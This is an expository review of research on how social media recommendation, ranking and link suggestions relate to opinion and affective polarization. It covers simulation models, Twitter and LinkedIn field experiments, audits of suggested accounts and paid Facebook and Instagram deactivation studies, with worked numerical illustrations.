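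In simulations by Sîrbu and colleagues, a population with a tolerance of 0.35 reached a single opinion when there was no bias, but separate groups began to appear once the bias, b, reached 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.32, the simulations averaged close to two groups at b = 1.6. With a tolerance above 0.4, everyone eventually agreed at every level of bias they tested.

Agreement could take a very long time, though. At a tolerance of 0.4, the reported growth rate implies that consensus takes about 20 times as long when b is 1.5 as when it is 1. A real debate might end or change subject long before then, so a population that would eventually agree could look divided the whole time it was observed.

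Sîrbu and colleagues measure polarization as the average distance between people's opinions. Their model can produce separate groups, but nobody in it can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, because the average of two opinions always lies between them. The model also leaves out the social network. Both people change their opinions at every successful meeting, whereas a post normally influences only its reader.

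### Showing people what they already believe

A model with only two possible opinions produces different results. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) simulated 100,000 users who each hold opinion A or B. Each user's feed shows up to 20 of the posts waiting from friends. If 30 percent of the posts in the feed support A, the user has a 30 percent chance of adopting A. The study compared feeds that chose posts at random, by age, or by agreement with the user's current opinion.

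A population that started evenly divided stayed that way under every filter. When 20 percent started with A and 80 percent with B, the random and time-ordered feeds preserved those shares, but the feed that favored agreement shrank the minority, mostly within the first 200 steps.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 80 of 100 users hold B and 20 hold A. Each has 40 posts waiting, 8 for A and 32 for B, and sees 20 of them. The chance that a user switches equals the share of posts in their feed that support the other opinion. A random feed contains on average 4 posts for A and 16 for B, so 20 percent of B's supporters and 80 percent of A's switch on average. That is 16 users in each direction, so the totals don't change. If the feed puts agreeable posts first, B's supporters see only posts for B and never switch. A's supporters see all 8 posts for A, followed by 12 for B, so 60 percent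 of them switch on average, and the minority falls from 20 users to 8.

With an even split, everyone has 20 agreeable posts available and sees nothing else, so nobody switches. The same filter can preserve a division or move the population toward consensus, depending on how many people hold each view at the start. Echo chambers were also stronger in networks where a user's friends tended to know each other, or where ties linked only people close together, because a local minority could then be a majority among its own friends.

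Perra and Rocha also let the platform insert posts supporting one opinion into everybody's feed, and even a small share of such posts shifted the population. Suppose one post in 20 always supports A and the other 19 are a representative sample. If half the population starts with A and everyone updates at once, the share holding A becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, or 52.5 percent. After 20 rounds it is about 82 percent, and it keeps rising toward 100. This large effect depends on assuming that people have no lasting views of their own.

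### When personalization reduces polarization

Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalization increases polarization depends largely on the influence rule. Keijzer and Mäs (2022) explain this in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* by comparing reinforcement with rejection, their name for repulsion.

Reinforcement models assume that people who lean the same way make each other more extreme, often by exchanging arguments. Suppose Maya opposes a carbon tax because of fuel prices and a friend opposes it because of jobs. After they talk, each has two reasons to oppose it, and both may oppose it more firmly. Talking to Leo, who supports the tax, would instead give Maya reasons to support it. Personalization increases polarization in these models because conversations between people who agree take the place of conversations like the one with Leo.

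In the model with repulsion, conversations with Leo push Maya to the extreme. Personalization prevents many of these conversations, so the filter bubble it creates protects people from becoming polarized. It also pairs the most extreme users with similar but slightly more moderate people, who gradually draw them toward the center.

*Polarization on Social Media* illustrates this with a simulation of 50 users, each of whom hears only from those with the most similar opinions. When each user could hear from about 80 percent of the others and disagreement easily repelled them, they split into two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale. Opinions stayed much closer together when each user could hear from only a few others, unless users were very easily repelled.

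Keijzer and Mäs also warn against dismissing personalization just because its measured effect on exposure is small, as Bakshy and colleagues found on Facebook. Models of influence often have tipping points, where a slight decrease in contact between groups could turn eventual consensus into lasting division. This is a good reason not to assume that small causes have small effects, but it does not show that any platform is near a tipping point.

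### What Dutch Facebook users did

To see which influence rule is more realistic, *Polarization on Social Media* tested its formula on people recruited through Facebook advertisements in the Netherlands in 2020. In the first of two experiments, 199 people gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinational companies, read a short argument about each that looked like a Facebook post, and gave their opinions again.

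On average, the results fit an influence that weakens as the reader and the argument get further apart, and that pushes the reader away only when the gap is more than about 80 percent of the scale. By these estimates, Leo's post would still move Maya toward him, but only from 0.20 to about 0.23. In 10,000 runs of the researchers' simulation using these estimates, opinions were less polarized when users could hear from more people, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh the pull toward agreement.

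This is evidence against the idea that filter bubbles protect people, but it is not strong. Support for any repulsion was weak, and the researchers avoided the most divisive topics, on which people might be easier to repel. The sample also overrepresented highly educated people and supporters of the green party GroenLinks.

Distance may not be the right measure either. In the first experiment, right-wing readers tended to move away from arguments phrased in terms of harm and fairness, values that usually appeal more to the left. The fitted model predicts that the most right-wing readers would move away from such arguments even when they already agreed with the position. A week later, moral wording no longer helped explain opinions, though the overall influence of the arguments had not faded.

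The second experiment, with 272 participants, replaced the researchers' arguments with statements by participants in the first. Changes in readers' opinions were indistinguishable from those of participants who read nothing. The simulation used only the estimates from the first experiment, so it may exaggerate how much ordinary posts influence people.

### Linking people who keep a view of their own

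Most work on link recommendation uses the same few influence rules. One common choice is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbors' expressed opinions with a fixed view of their own. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, call the weight on the fixed view "stubbornness". When the fixed view has a weight of one and each tie has weight w, a person's expressed opinion settles at

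zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

where sᵢ is the fixed view and zᵢ is the expressed opinion.

Take two people with fixed views of 0 and 1. Without a tie, they express those views. If a recommender links them with a weight of one, their opinions must satisfy

z₁ = (0 + z₂) / 2 and z₂ = (1 + z₁) / 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives z₁ = (1 + z₁)/4, so z₁ is 1/3 and z₂ is 2/3. The link closes two thirds of the gap, but the fixed views keep the two people from agreeing completely. Even if the link were five times as strong, they would settle at 5/11 and 6/11.

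Fixed views also limit how far a platform can shift opinions by inserting posts. In the earlier example, one inserted post in 20 eventually converted everyone. If people gave half the weight to a fixed view and half to the same feed, the average opinion would rise from 0.50 and settle at about 0.52.

Researchers who use this model often measure conflict as the sum of polarization (the squared distances of opinions from the average) and disagreement (the squared differences across ties). Before the link, the pair's polarization is 0.5² + 0.5², or 1/2, and disagreement is 0 because they have no tie. After the link, polarization is 1/18 and disagreement is 1/9, so conflict falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Disagreement rises only because the measure now includes the difference between these two people.

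By the same algebra, adding a tie to any network with two-way ties never increases total conflict, and it reduces conflict unless the two people already express the same opinion. Recommending friends of friends therefore cannot increase total conflict as long as people keep their old friends. In the structural-similarity model, however, every new friend replaces an old one, so the network can lose ties between opponents. The models' results differ partly because of their assumptions about influence and partly because of whether they let people add friends without dropping old ones.

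A platform also needs suggestions that users will accept. Wang and Kleinberg (2023) used the Friedkin–Johnsen model to compare how relevant suggested links are with how much they reduce conflict. They found that recommending relevant links sometimes also reduces conflict. How far this applies outside the model depends on whether people moderate what they say after meeting someone they disagree with.

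According to Gezha and Kozitsin, Cinus and colleagues (2022) found that recommending people can strengthen echo chambers if the network already has enough homophily. The shared-friend counts calculated earlier may explain why. When 11 percent of ties cross between two equal groups, a user shares about four times as many friends with a typical stranger from her own group as with one from the other group. When 45 percent of ties cross, she shares only about 2 percent more, so a recommender that counts shared friends has almost no political pattern to reinforce.

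### A network that separates before opinions do

People on social media read recommended posts and change whom they follow at the same time. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) includes both processes in a bounded-confidence model of 500 users, who each follow about 15 others and see ten recommended posts. Users' opinions move toward the average of the posts they find acceptable. Users also sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow someone whose recommended post they find acceptable.

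How quickly people change their minds partly determines whether the network separates before or after opinions divide. Suppose a user replaces someone she follows about once every 40 steps. If she closes 5 percent of the remaining gap between her opinion and a fixed target at each step, she closes 87 percent of the original gap in 40 steps, compared with 18 percent if she closes 0.5 percent at each step. In runs with similar settings, users who changed their minds quickly formed opposing camps before the network separated, while slower users separated first, when their opinions were still spread out.

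Zhao and colleagues then compared two recommenders across 1,024 combinations of settings. One shows posts with opinions close to the user's, as an idealized content ranker might. The other imitates link recommendation by showing recent posts from strangers who share the most connections with the user. When users changed their opinions and their ties at comparable rates, the opinion-based recommender made the network more likely to separate first.

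The timing of measurement also matters, because a survey early in the process could find little opinion polarization and miss that people had already stopped following those who disagreed with them.

Runs in which the network separated early almost always ended in consensus when users could not repost, but a substantial share ended in separate camps when they could. Reposts exposed users to opinions their contacts did not hold, which led to more unfollowing. Among the runs that reached consensus, the opinion-based recommender tended to produce less polarization along the way. The claim in the paper's summary that content recommendation delays polarization but eventually worsens it therefore holds only under some conditions.

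The researchers suggest using different recommenders at different stages. Once groups have hardened, for example, a platform could recommend accounts based on shared connections instead of shared opinions. This may work better than matching by opinion alone, but results from the structural-similarity model suggest that relying heavily on shared connections could divide the network further. Under both recommenders in the new model, users unfollow only people they disagree with, so the users themselves cause some of the separation.

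### When wider contact deepens division

None of these models includes dislike. *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) offers a way to connect it with influence by modeling sorting, the process by which opinions, tastes and other identities line up with party.

The argument starts from an older idea that societies with many conflicts can be stable if people who are opponents in one conflict are allies in another. Törnberg, interviewed in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022), gives the example of two people who vote for different parties but support the same football team. They are sometimes on the same side, which helps them understand each other. If their team, car and view on masks all come to match their party, they have nothing left in common.

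In Törnberg's model, such overlapping conflicts persist when people interact locally, but align with party when people interact beyond their surroundings. Suppose that almost everyone in one town drives a pickup and almost everyone in another cycles, whatever their party. Neighbors from opposing parties then share a way of getting around. Now suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans live in the cycling town, and the internet connects people in both towns with others who share their party. If they gradually copy the majority of their party, Democrats everywhere will cycle and Republicans everywhere will drive pickups. Everyone has become more like the people they talk to, without repulsion, but neighbors from opposing parties no longer share a way of getting around.

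Törnberg blames polarization on contact outside a "local bubble", which is almost the reverse of the filter-bubble argument. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), he compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form, develop strong identities and come into conflict.

The two arguments are not complete opposites, because both local and distant contacts can share a person's politics. A Democrat whose feed was full of Democrats from all over the country would be in a filter bubble, but she would also be exposed to her party's national habits, which is enough to produce sorting in the example of the two towns. Restricting her feed to opposing views would not restore the local mix that Törnberg considers important.

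Törnberg's explanation is also about digital media in general. A chronological feed or a discussion forum can connect distant people too, so evidence for the model would not by itself show that recommendation algorithms cause affective polarization. In the interview, he says that platforms make matters worse by highlighting conflict to hold people's attention, but this is a separate claim about ranking.

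Sorting seems to increase partisan dislike. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* estimates that attitudinal sorting, the growing alignment of attitudes with party, can explain 53 to 63 percent of the increase in American affective polarization since 1980, while demographic sorting explains at most 2.5 percent. The study also concludes that the relationship between attitudinal sorting and affective polarization is probably causal. But attitudinal sorting has been rising since 1972, long before social media, and the study does not show that wider online contact caused this sorting.

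The assumption that local life is politically mixed is also open to doubt. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* reports that Americans generally have limited contact with supporters of the other party, even within their own city or neighborhood. If local life is already politically one-sided, digital media have less mixing to disrupt.

*Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* suggests that contact among similar people is not enough to produce sorting. In its simulations, opinions on different issues lined up only when people favored members of their own side whose opinions were politically consistent with one another. For example, a Democrat would prefer a fellow Democrat who is liberal on both guns and taxes to one who is liberal only on guns.

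### Which assumptions rest on data

Researchers have compared some of these assumptions with data, but have checked different parts of different models. For example, in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023) matched a model of recommendations to the behavior of users of the music site last.fm. In that model, polarization means users split into groups that each focus on a single item, which is very different from disliking a political party.

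| Model | What researchers compared with data | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Nothing in the simulations | People's tolerance and the strength of the algorithm's bias |
| Perra and Rocha | The uneven activity of users, based on earlier studies of online networks | That people switch opinions in proportion to the posts they see |
| *Polarization on Social Media* | How Dutch Facebook users responded to a political argument | How the platform chooses whom each user hears from |
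| Zhao and colleagues | An earlier finding that link recommendation creates more closed triangles of ties | How fast people change opinions, unfollow others and repost |
| *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* | The pattern of 24,035 opinions on 67 topics | That the matching pattern arose through the modeled process |
| Bellina and colleagues | Listening behavior on last.fm | That political opinions would respond like musical tastes |

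As with the Twitter debates that Baumann and colleagues used, matching an overall pattern is weaker evidence than measuring how people respond, because two camps on a platform could result from either reinforcement among friends or repulsion between opponents.

The Dutch experiments come closest to measuring the influence rule, but they measured opinions, not feelings toward the other side. Those feelings could matter a lot, because in the simulations in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, animosity toward the other group is enough to polarize a population when it is stronger than favoritism toward one's own.

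## What is known about recommended ties on real platforms

Link recommendation can increase affective polarization on a real platform only if the suggestions change whom people connect with, the new ties are more partisan than the ones people would have formed anyway, and those ties make people feel worse about the other side. Field studies give good evidence that suggestions change networks, but much less evidence about the politics of the new ties or their effect on hostility.

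### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

On July 30, 2010, Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box of suggested accounts, and gave it to all users within about a week. Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues write in *WTF* that it created millions of connections a day, based on shared interests and common connections. That figure may include ties that would have formed anyway, since someone who follows a suggested colleague might have found him without the suggestion. It may also miss ties the feature prompted indirectly, since someone who ignores a suggestion might remember the name and follow the account later.

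Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared all new ties on Twitter in the four weeks before and after it launched recommendations. The daily average rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million, an increase they put at 22 percent. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the recommendations were probably responsible. If so, nearly one in five of the ties formed after the launch would not have existed without them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, mention reports attributing more than half of all links to recommendations, but this figure may include ties that people would have formed anyway.

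Popular accounts gained the most. Those with at least 100,000 followers gained new ones about 50 percent faster than before, compared with roughly 15 percent for accounts with fewer than 10,000. This is partly because a recommender that suggests friends of friends shows accounts roughly in proportion to their followers, so an account with 100,000 followers comes up about 100 times as often as one with 1,000. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts.

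Famous accounts rarely follow back, so many of the new ties carried influence in only one direction, whereas friends in the structural-similarity model influence each other. The suggestions also increased triadic closure, which can split a network in that model. But Su and colleagues did not measure any kind of polarization or examine whether the popular accounts were political.

### Randomized suggestions on Twitter and LinkedIn

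A later experiment randomized the suggestions. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) studied people who joined Twitter in 2016. About 500,000 of them had potential contacts in several separate clusters. The researchers put 20 accounts from one, two or three clusters at the top of some people's suggestions, while a control group saw Twitter's usual list.

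Among people who followed exactly those 20 accounts, the one-cluster group's contacts were 64 percent more similar to one another, judged by who else followed them, than the three-cluster group's, and the difference persisted over time. A platform can therefore make a newcomer's network more or less tightly knit by changing one list of suggestions. But only about 2 percent of the participants followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts, and among people who followed 30 accounts, the groups' networks hardly differed. The researchers found no significant differences in whether people kept using Twitter or in how much they posted and liked. They did not measure political attitudes.

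In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for more than 20 million members worldwide. Some versions led members to form more ties with people who shared few of their connections. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) found that suggesting more distant connections helped job opportunities spread. Such suggestions moderate opinions in the model by Santos and colleagues, but the LinkedIn study measured jobs, not polarization.

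### How long recommended ties last

Suggestions can keep shaping a network after a platform stops making them. Zhang and colleagues simulated a growing network of two equal groups, in which newcomers meet some strangers and then some of those strangers' friends. For part of the time, a recommender added further ties. If it connects Alice and Bob, a newcomer who later befriends Bob may meet Alice through him and form a tie that the recommender never suggested.

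In a simulation, suggesting people with similar traits increased homophily, and suggesting random friends of friends reduced it. Both effects faded after the recommendations stopped, and they faded faster when the researchers removed the indirect ties. The people in the simulation had traits but no feelings about the other group.

Real users also keep most of the accounts they follow. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Over six months, 0.52 percent of these ties ended each month. At that rate, about 94 percent would remain after a year. Users were 31 percent more likely to unfollow other accounts than these, or about 0.7 percent a month.

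If Twitter users unfollow so few accounts, their networks should separate more slowly than in the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, where each new friend replaces an old one.

### Preference for one's own party

Even a politically neutral recommender can produce one-sided networks if users prefer their own side. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, measured this preference without using Twitter's suggestions. They created accounts that looked like ordinary supporters of one party or the other, then followed 842 users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. These users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party, a difference of 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14 and 5 percent.

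Suppose a recommender shows a Democrat 100 Democratic and 100 Republican strangers, and she accepts them at those rates, gaining 14 Democrats and 5 Republicans. Then 74 percent of her new ties are with her own party, even though the suggestions were balanced. Someone who saw only her network might attribute the imbalance to the algorithm.

The algorithm can also add to her preference. According to Su and colleagues, Twitter in 2016 ranked some suggestions by how likely they were to lead two people to follow each other. Such a ranking could favor Democrats without any information about parties, because people like her had accepted similar accounts before. If it showed her 150 Democrats and 50 Republicans, she would gain 21 ties to Democrats and 2.5 to Republicans, so 89 percent of her new ties would be with her own side. The algorithm's contribution is the rise from 74 to 89 percent, and measuring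 it requires a record of both what the platform suggested and whom she followed.

*Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment on the reasons for this preference. In January and February 2023, the researchers had accounts follow 3,013 politically active Twitter users. When the accounts looked human, users were 17.9 percentage points more likely to follow back an account from their own party than one from the other. When the accounts were openly bots, the difference was only 4.7 points, although people in a pretest had expected human and bot accounts to be equally informative. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from wanting to connect with people from one's own party, not just to see agreeable posts. Users favored accounts from their own party over politically neutral ones about as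 strongly as they favored neutral accounts over those from the other party.

In a separate survey of 990 people with Twitter accounts, those who disliked the other party more were less willing to follow back neutral or opposing accounts. Hostility may therefore influence whom people follow, so a correlation between hostility and a one-sided network does not show that the network caused the hostility.

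### The politics of Twitter's suggestions in 2022

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) audited Twitter's account suggestions during the 2022 American midterm elections. They created 20 automated accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter suggested, and the other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also examined 928 real followers of the same candidates.

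| Share of followed accounts on the candidate's side | Started with a Democrat | Started with a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| Retweeted accounts | 51.2% | 78.9% |
| Real followers' networks | 46.7% | 42.5% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided networks, which is evidence against the claim that recommended ties are more partisan than others. The suggested accounts also followed each other more than the retweeted accounts did. Their networks were therefore densely connected, like an echo chamber, but not politically uniform, so shared connections don't reliably indicate shared politics.

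A smaller share from one side doesn't have to mean a larger share from the other, because many accounts were neutral or barely political. The audit's index of cross-party ties can't be used to tell which happened, since most of its published values match those obtained by counting neutral accounts as outsiders. Suggested accounts typically had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 for retweeted ones, so some of the apparent balance may come from celebrities. But two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

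The audit had only four or five usable accounts in each group that relied on suggestions. These accounts followed whatever Twitter suggested and never liked or posted anything. A real partisan would choose among the suggestions and might then receive more partisan ones. Neither comparison shows what would happen without a recommender, because retweets are often partisan and the real followers could also use Twitter's suggestions.

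Studies of other platforms found similar results, though they did not examine political parties. Zhang and colleagues report that several recommenders reduced homophily between groups on IBM's SocialBlue network. On Flickr and Tumblr, recommended ties were more diverse than the ones users formed on their own.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) used the same automated accounts in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* and found that the politics of the users an account followed predicted the slant of its timeline better than the ranking did. The ranking added only a small shift to the right.

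There appears to be no comparable audit of suggested accounts from 2025 or 2026. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a six-week audit of X during the 2024 presidential election, examined posts in the feed instead. About half came from accounts the user didn't follow, so follows may now determine less of what people see. In a *Wall Street Journal* test that year, X often suggested its owner, Elon Musk, as the first account for new users to follow, according to To Vima's *X Algorithm Feeds Users Political Content Whether They Want It or Not*. Musk had the most followers on X, so the suggestions could reflect a preference for popular accounts rather than a political aim.

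### Paying people to unfollow partisan influencers

The best evidence that following particular accounts affects hostility comes from experiments in which people unfollowed them. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, reports two experiments on Twitter/X, with 494 and 1,133 participants, that paid people to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds, and their engagement did not fall.

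The 23.5 percent improvement is hard to compare with results in degrees because its size depends on the control group's rating of the other party. If that rating was 20 degrees, the improvement would be 4.7 degrees, more than twice the effect of hiding nearly all hostile posts on X for a week. If it was 10 degrees, the improvement would be only 2.35 degrees. The samples were also fairly small for this field, and people paid to unfollow partisan accounts could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, though such guessing is a less convincing explanation for an effect that lasts six months.

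The experiments show that ending these ties can reduce hostility, but they don't show that a recommender created the ties. Suppose a woman follows four such influencers, one of them because of a suggestion, and unfollowing all four makes her 4.7 degrees warmer toward the other party. If each influencer had the same effect, the suggestion would account for about 1.2 degrees. Nobody has measured how many hyperpartisan follows come from suggestions.

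In Levy's study, offering people opposing news outlets to follow slightly reduced hostility. X's ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists but did not detectably change their affective polarization. Rand, who worked on both follow-back studies, says in Technology Networks' *How Partisan Politics Leads to Echo Chambers on Social Media* that it is unclear whether ties across party lines reduce polarization.

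### An experiment that would test the whole argument

Neither these studies nor the platform studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2023 randomized a platform's link recommendations and measured affective polarization. Levy's experiment came closest, but he chose the pages himself and they belonged to news outlets, so it did not test an algorithm that connects people.

A direct test could randomly give new users a platform's normal suggestions, suggestions with fewer shared connections, or none. Comparing normal suggestions with none would show whether the recommender raises hostility, and comparing the two kinds of suggestions would show whether a redesign could lower it. Researchers would record the politics of every suggested and followed account, and ask for thermometer ratings at the start, after several months, and after the suggestions stopped. Giving half of each group a chronological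 feed would help separate the effect of the ties from that of the ranking.

The experiment would have to be large. If thermometer gaps varied as much as they did in 1978, reliably detecting a difference of 1.5 degrees would take about 5,000 people per group. If only 2 percent of users followed the suggestions, as in the 2016 experiment, and their gaps changed by 5 degrees while everyone else's stayed the same, the intention-to-treat effect would be 0.1 degrees. Detecting that would take more than a million people per group. Paying users to accept suggestions would reduce that number but make the experiment less like ordinary use.

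Spillovers between users are harder to handle, because a new tie can also change the network of someone in the control group. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such experiments, the estimated effects on homophily were too large for one recommender and too small for the other, even after a correction for spillovers. Assigning whole communities with few ties between them, such as separate universities, to treatment or control would reduce the problem. But people in one community resemble and influence each other, so a thousand students at one university would provide much less information than a thousand spread across many.

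## Effects on whole platforms and whole countries

Spillovers are a problem for feed experiments too, because the participants' friends and the politicians they followed behaved as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, those people might also change their behavior, and the effects could build up over years.

### When everyone's feed changes

Suppose a new ranking directly narrows each user's thermometer gap by b degrees, and that each user's gap also moves by a fraction g of the average change among her contacts. If everyone ends up with the same total change, c, then

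c = b + g × c, which gives c = b / (1 − g)

The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees. If 30 percent of any change passes on through contacts, that direct change produces another 0.45 degrees through users' contacts, then 0.135 through their contacts, and so on, for a total of 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1 degrees. An experiment on scattered users measures only the 1.5, because hardly any of a participant's contacts have the new feed.

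The 30 percent is invented, and none of the feed experiments measured the real figure. At 10 percent the total would be 1.7 degrees, and at 60 percent it would be 3.75.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, but the effect could shrink if people adapt. Suppose writers learn to express contempt in wording that the ranker misses, and the direct effect falls by half, to 0.75 degrees. If the same 30 percent still passes on, the total would be about 1.1 degrees, less than the experiment measured.

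Short experiments can also miss slow effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year on a ranked feed widens the gap by 0.2 degrees and a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each year. One year's effect would be less than 0.01 SD at the 1978 spread, too small for any of these experiments to detect. After ten years the gap would be 1.3 degrees wider, and the increase would eventually level off at 2 degrees.

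### Do writers respond to ranking?

Ranking may also affect hostility by changing what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues this about misinformation. In his account, engagement-based ranking is a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads and the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. The same reasoning could apply to hostile posts.

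Suppose half of the political posts on a platform are hostile. The ranking gives a hostile post 10 percent more readers than a calm one, and each month writers produce each kind in proportion to the readers it reached the month before. After ten months there are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, hostile posts for every calm one, so 72 percent of political posts are hostile. Researchers who then compared a chronological feed with the ranked one would find that hostile posts made up 72 percent of political posts in the first and 74 percent in the second. They would measure a difference of 2 points, although ranking had raised the hostile share by more than 20 points.

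Clementson uses the argument to explain how Meta's null results from 2020 and the mixed results from X in 2023 could coexist with serious harm. His point about what those experiments can detect is fair, but a platform where writers ignored the ranking could produce the same null results, so the results don't support his argument over that alternative.

Ranking can change the supply in this way only if it rewards hostility and writers respond to the reward. Evidence that it rewards hostility is mixed. Twitter's ranked feed favored hostile political tweets in 2023, but in Piccardi's 2024 data such posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones.

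There is much less evidence that writers respond. None of the feed experiments followed politicians or publishers while the ranking changed for their audiences. Piccardi's participants did not post significantly more or less when their feeds changed, but their readers' feeds stayed the same, so they had no new reward to respond to.

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that platforms have amplified a small group of extreme voices who dominate discussion. If writers do respond, a modest change in how this group writes would reach far more readers than the same change among ordinary users.

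A better test would follow the same writers before and after a platform changed its ranking, and compare their posts with their writing for readers elsewhere. Suppose the hostile share of senators' posts rose from 30 to 40 percent after the change, while the share in their email newsletters rose from 30 to 36 percent. The ranking change would then explain about 4 points of the 10-point increase in posts, provided nothing else had affected the posts alone.

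### Paying Americans to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can also study the effects of a whole platform with a deactivation experiment, in which they pay randomly chosen users to close their accounts for a while. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, as part of the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 feed experiments. They studied 19,857 American Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. In late September 2020, 27 percent of each sample deactivated their accounts for six weeks in return for $150. The rest, who formed the control group, deactivated theirs for one week in return for $25, so they had a similar experience but spent about five weeks less off the platform.

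The index of affective polarization compared how favorably participants viewed each party's supporters and candidates, and how smart they thought the people in each party were. After the election, the index was 0.031 SD lower among people who had left Facebook and 0.030 SD lower among people who had left Instagram. These figures are estimates of the effect of staying off the platform. The intention-to-treat effect for Facebook would be roughly 0.026 SD, because daily use fell by about 83 percent.

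Allcott and colleagues call the effects precisely estimated and close to zero. Neither the Facebook effect nor the Instagram effect is statistically significant by the standard they set in advance. The Facebook interval runs from −0.062 to just below zero, so that effect would be significant by the usual test on its own, but not after correction for the number of outcomes. The Instagram interval runs from −0.064 to 0.003.

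Whether the Facebook estimate is "close to zero" depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues note that American affective polarization has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, the estimate equals about a year and a half of growth, and its interval extends to nearly three years. The estimate is also about as large as the reduction from the redesigned feeds in 2024.

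Two separate samples also produced nearly the same estimate. If leaving either platform has the same effect, combining the two results gives a reduction of about 0.03 SD, with an interval of very roughly −0.05 to −0.01. This makes a small real effect more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because the decision to combine the results came after seeing that they agreed.

Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists (2020) had earlier paid Americans to leave Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant, and issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD, which was. In the 2020 election study, by contrast, the researchers could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD. They suggest the results may differ because a presidential campaign exposes people to politics whether or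 not they use Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues. The two results for affective polarization don't conflict, since a reduction of 0.06 SD lies just inside the 2020 interval.

### Why leaving a platform is not a test of its algorithm

People who leave Facebook lose its ranking along with their friends' posts, political advertisements, groups and news. Many participants who left Facebook or Instagram in 2020 also partly replaced it with another ranked feed. Among those who let the researchers track their phones, the control group used Facebook's app for about 43 minutes a day. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 more on news apps. People who left Instagram, which took up only 16 minutes a day, spent about 8 more minutes on other social apps.

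Suppose Facebook's ranking widens a woman's thermometer gap by 2 degrees, while posts from friends in the other party narrow it by 1.5. If she leaves Facebook, she loses both influences and her gap narrows by 0.5 degrees. If the apps she uses instead widen it by 0.3, the gap ends up only 0.2 degrees narrower, a tenth of the ranking's effect. The effect of leaving can also overstate the effect of ranking. If leaving had narrowed her gap by 2 degrees, the whole change might have come from no longer seeing campaign advertisements or an angry local group.

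A deactivation experiment therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the algorithm's effect, even for the people who leave. The rest of the country also stays on the platform. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that closing Facebook for many people could change how they get information and what news organizations cover.

The experiment probably also had small spillovers. People who left Facebook took part in politics 0.167 SD less, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Their friends presumably saw fewer political posts as a result, but the researchers measured hostility only among the participants.

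Another limit is that the participants may differ from users who did not take part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and the analysis included the 19,857 who answered, agreed to leave and used the platform enough. Weighting made the sample resemble American users on traits such as party, race and education, but the sample still lacked people who would refuse to give up Facebook for $150, and their feelings may depend more on the platform.

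### When leaving Facebook made attitudes worse

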